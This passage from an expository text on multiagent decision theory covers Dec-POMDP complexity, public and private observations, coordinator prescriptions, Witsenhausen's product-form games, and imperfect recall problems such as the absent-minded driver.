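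The problem stays NEXP-complete even if the agents' observations together always reveal the state. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) point out in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* that settling for a nearly optimal joint strategy doesn't reduce the complexity either.

### Each step as a game in possible-worlds form

A single agent in a POMDP can forget the details of what it has seen, as long as it keeps a probability distribution over the current state. This distribution contains everything the agent needs to choose its later actions. With two agents, the distribution isn't enough, because agent 1 also has to predict what agent 2 will do, which depends on what agent 2 has seen.

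A planner for the whole team can instead use the *occupancy state*, a joint probability distribution over the current state and everything each agent has seen and done. In the rescue, before anyone moves, this is the prior over the eight worlds. Of the four worlds with the victim on the left, the one with two correct signals has probability 0.32, the two with one wrong signal have probability 0.08 each, and the one with two wrong signals has probability 0.02. The four worlds with the victim on the right have the same probabilities.

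Once the strategies for the earlier steps are fixed, each later step of a Dec-POMDP is also a common-payoff game in possible-worlds form. A world consists of the state and all the agents' histories, the prior is the occupancy state, and each agent observes its own history. The payoff is the immediate reward plus the expected reward from optimal play afterwards. Garrido-Merchán lists this among the exact reductions, which are those guaranteed by a theorem. However, the number of worlds can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and computing the payoffs requires already knowing how the team should play later.

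### Public and private observations

When agents move once, the modeller can find what is common knowledge by following links between worlds that some agent can't tell apart. In a longer game, the links are between whole histories, and there may be too many to follow. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) therefore splits each agent's observation into a private part and a public part that everyone receives. The result is a *factored-observation stochastic game*.

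Information is public if the agents receive it in a way that makes it obvious that they all have it. Examples are a card placed face up, a move on a board, or a remark made aloud in a group. Kovařík and colleagues contrast this with a traveller who would like a lift from the airport and a friend who would be happy to give one. Each knows what the other would like, but unless they have talked about it, this knowledge isn't public, and the traveller should probably take a taxi.

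The sequence of public observations so far is the *public state*. Each agent's observations include it, so every agent can distinguish histories with different public states. Links therefore connect only histories with the same public state, and whatever holds in every history with a given public state is common knowledge there. A fact can also be common knowledge without holding in all of those histories. For example, if two agents always receive identical private letters, the letters' contents are common knowledge even though the public state doesn't include them.

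In poker, the bets are public and the players' cards are private. Kuhn poker is a tiny version in which two players each hold one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose the first player always checks (declines to bet) with a jack or queen, and checks two thirds of the time with a king. After a check, someone who knows this strategy but sees only the betting gives the jack, queen and king probabilities in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2/3, or 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. A program can then study the rest of the game using the public state and such probabilities for each player's card, without considering other ways the betting might have gone.

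An ordinary game tree doesn't contain enough information to extend the description to several moves, because it shows only what an agent knows when that agent moves. Kovařík and colleagues give two games that have the same tree but differ in which information is public. They also test the best existing method for recovering public information from a tree. Along one hand of Texas hold 'em, it finds five public states instead of the expected twelve.

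When agents share a payoff, public observations let them act almost like a single agent. In a 2013 construction by Nayyar and colleagues, an imaginary coordinator sees only what is public. At each step, it gives every agent a *prescription*, a function from the agent's private information to an action. A prescription is a strategy for one step in possible-worlds form. The agents don't need a real coordinator, because each can run the same program on the same public observations.

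If rescuer 1's choice of door is public, the coordinator first prescribes "follow your signal" to rescuer 1. Once rescuer 1 has entered a door, the coordinator prescribes the same door to rescuer 2, regardless of rescuer 2's signal. The coordinator has only a few prescriptions to choose from in this example, but with three agents who each have eight possible pieces of private information and four actions, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 prescriptions per agent and about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations for a single step.

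Sokota and colleagues compared learning methods on six very small common-payoff games. A standard method applied to the coordinator's problem solved all six, while the best of the five methods without a coordinator solved four. The coordinator approach is most useful when little of the information is private.

### Letting observations depend on actions without fixing an order

In a stochastic game, the agents see something and then act at each time step. In 1971, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen proposed a model without time steps. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2022) turns this model into a description of games by adding players and their preferences.

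In this model, an agent's observation can depend on the world and on everyone's actions. With finitely many possibilities, we can write it as $\mathrm{OBS}(w, a, i)$, where $a = (a_1, \ldots, a_n)$. A strategy $S_i$ still gives one action for each observation. The outcome in world $w$ is a joint action that satisfies all of the equations

$$a_i = S_i\bigl(\mathrm{OBS}(w, a, i)\bigr) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \ldots, n.$$

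If observations depend only on the world, the right-hand sides don't contain $a$, and there is exactly one solution. Otherwise there may be one, several or none. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and each sees the other's choice. The table gives the joint actions that satisfy both strategies:

| | 2 copies | 2 does the opposite | 2 always plays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 copies** | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | none | (0, 0) |
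| **1 does the opposite** | none | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| **1 always plays 0** | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

If both agents copy each other's action, nothing determines whether they both play 0 or both play 1. If agent 1 copies agent 2 and agent 2 does the opposite of agent 1, their actions would have to be both equal and different. Heymann and colleagues call a model *playable* if every joint strategy has exactly one outcome in every world, so this model is not playable.

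In a playable model, no agent's observation depends on its own action. This condition isn't sufficient. The example meets it, since each agent sees only the other's action, but isn't playable. If agent 2 saw nothing and agent 1 still saw agent 2's action, the model would be playable, and the observations would require agent 2 to move first. The order can also vary between worlds. Suppose both agents see a coin flip, agent 2 sees agent 1's action on heads, and agent 1 sees agent 2's action on tails. Every joint strategy then has one outcome in each world, with agent 1 moving first on heads and agent 2 on tails.

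A game can be playable even when no order of moves is possible. In an example based on Witsenhausen's, three people sit around a table with their eyes closed. Each extends either the left hand to the left or the right hand to the right. If two hands meet, the third person hears a clap. Each person's strategy says which hand to extend after a clap and which after silence. All 64 joint strategies have exactly one outcome, so the game is playable, but nobody can go first because everyone has to know whether the other two have clapped before choosing a hand. Witsenhausen's *causality* condition rules out such cases by requiring a possible order of moves.

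The model is useful when the modeller knows what each player sees but not the order of moves, or when that order differs from world to world. The modeller then has to check that the game is playable, which a game tree or a clock would guarantee.

### Agents that forget

An agent that moves several times may forget things between moves. It has *perfect recall* if, at each move, it remembers everything it has seen and done. Agents in a stochastic game have perfect recall, since their strategies can depend on their whole history. In product form, a player who makes several decisions consists of several agents, one per decision, and the modeller specifies how much each agent knows about the earlier ones.

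Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, study what happens without perfect recall. Their forgetful agent, whose puzzle Halpern discusses, sees whether chance went left or right (each is equally likely) and either stops or goes on. If it goes on, it forgets what it saw and chooses L or R. Halpern and Pass give these payoffs:

| | Stop | Go on, then L | Go on, then R |
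|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance went left** | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| **Chance went right** | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The best plan is to stop if chance goes left, and to go on and choose R if chance goes right, for an expected payoff of (2 + 4)/2 = 3. But when chance goes left, the agent can see that going on and choosing L would give 3 instead of 2. If it switches to that plan and remembers having switched, it gets 3 after left and 4 after right, or 3.5 on average. If it switches but forgets having switched, it chooses R as originally planned and gets −6.

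Halpern wants the modeller to say both whether the agent remembers its current plan and whether it may change plans. If it may, changing plans should strictly speaking be one of the actions in the game.

Piccione and Rubinstein also mention an older interpretation, by Isbell in 1957, in which the decision maker is an organization whose members share the same interests but can't always communicate. The forgetful agent becomes two agents. The first sees the outcome of the chance move and decides whether to go on, and the second sees nothing and chooses L or R. As in the File Deletion Game, the second agent's choice matters only if the first decides to go on. This is a common-payoff game in possible-worlds form with two worlds, left and right.

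The plan worth 3 is the optimal joint strategy of this game. The plan that looks better after left is another Nash equilibrium, worth (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, in which the first agent goes on only after left and the second chooses L. After left, the first agent would prefer this equilibrium but can't reach it unless the second agent switches too. Whether the forgetful agent remembers switching corresponds to whether the first agent can send the second a message.

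Forgetting can go further than this. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a driver has to leave a highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one. Without randomizing, the best he can do is never exit, for a payoff of 1. If he exits with probability $p$ at each intersection, his expected payoff is

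$$4p(1-p) + (1-p)^2,$$

which has a maximum of 4/3 at $p = 1/3$. Randomizing between whole plans in advance would not help, because "always exit" gives 0 and "never exit" gives 1.

When the driver reaches an intersection, he may want to change his mind. With $p = 1/3$, he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so Piccione and Rubinstein have him assign probability 3/5 to being at the first. If he can change $p$ for this intersection and any later one, he does best with $p = 2/3$, which raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But he has learned nothing, since he already knew he would reach an intersection.

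Aumann, Hart and Perry responded that the driver should consider changing only his present action and take his behaviour at the other intersection as given. He then gets 1.6 whatever he does, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein find it hard to justify the assumption that he can't change his later actions as well.

Many models exclude such cases. Carminati and colleagues assume that players always know how many actions have been taken, which would let the driver tell the exits apart. According to Kovařík and colleagues, no real-world game can force people to forget what they have learned. They suggest treating forgetfulness as a property of a particular agent, or as a simplification that the modeller adds later, instead of building it into the description of the game.
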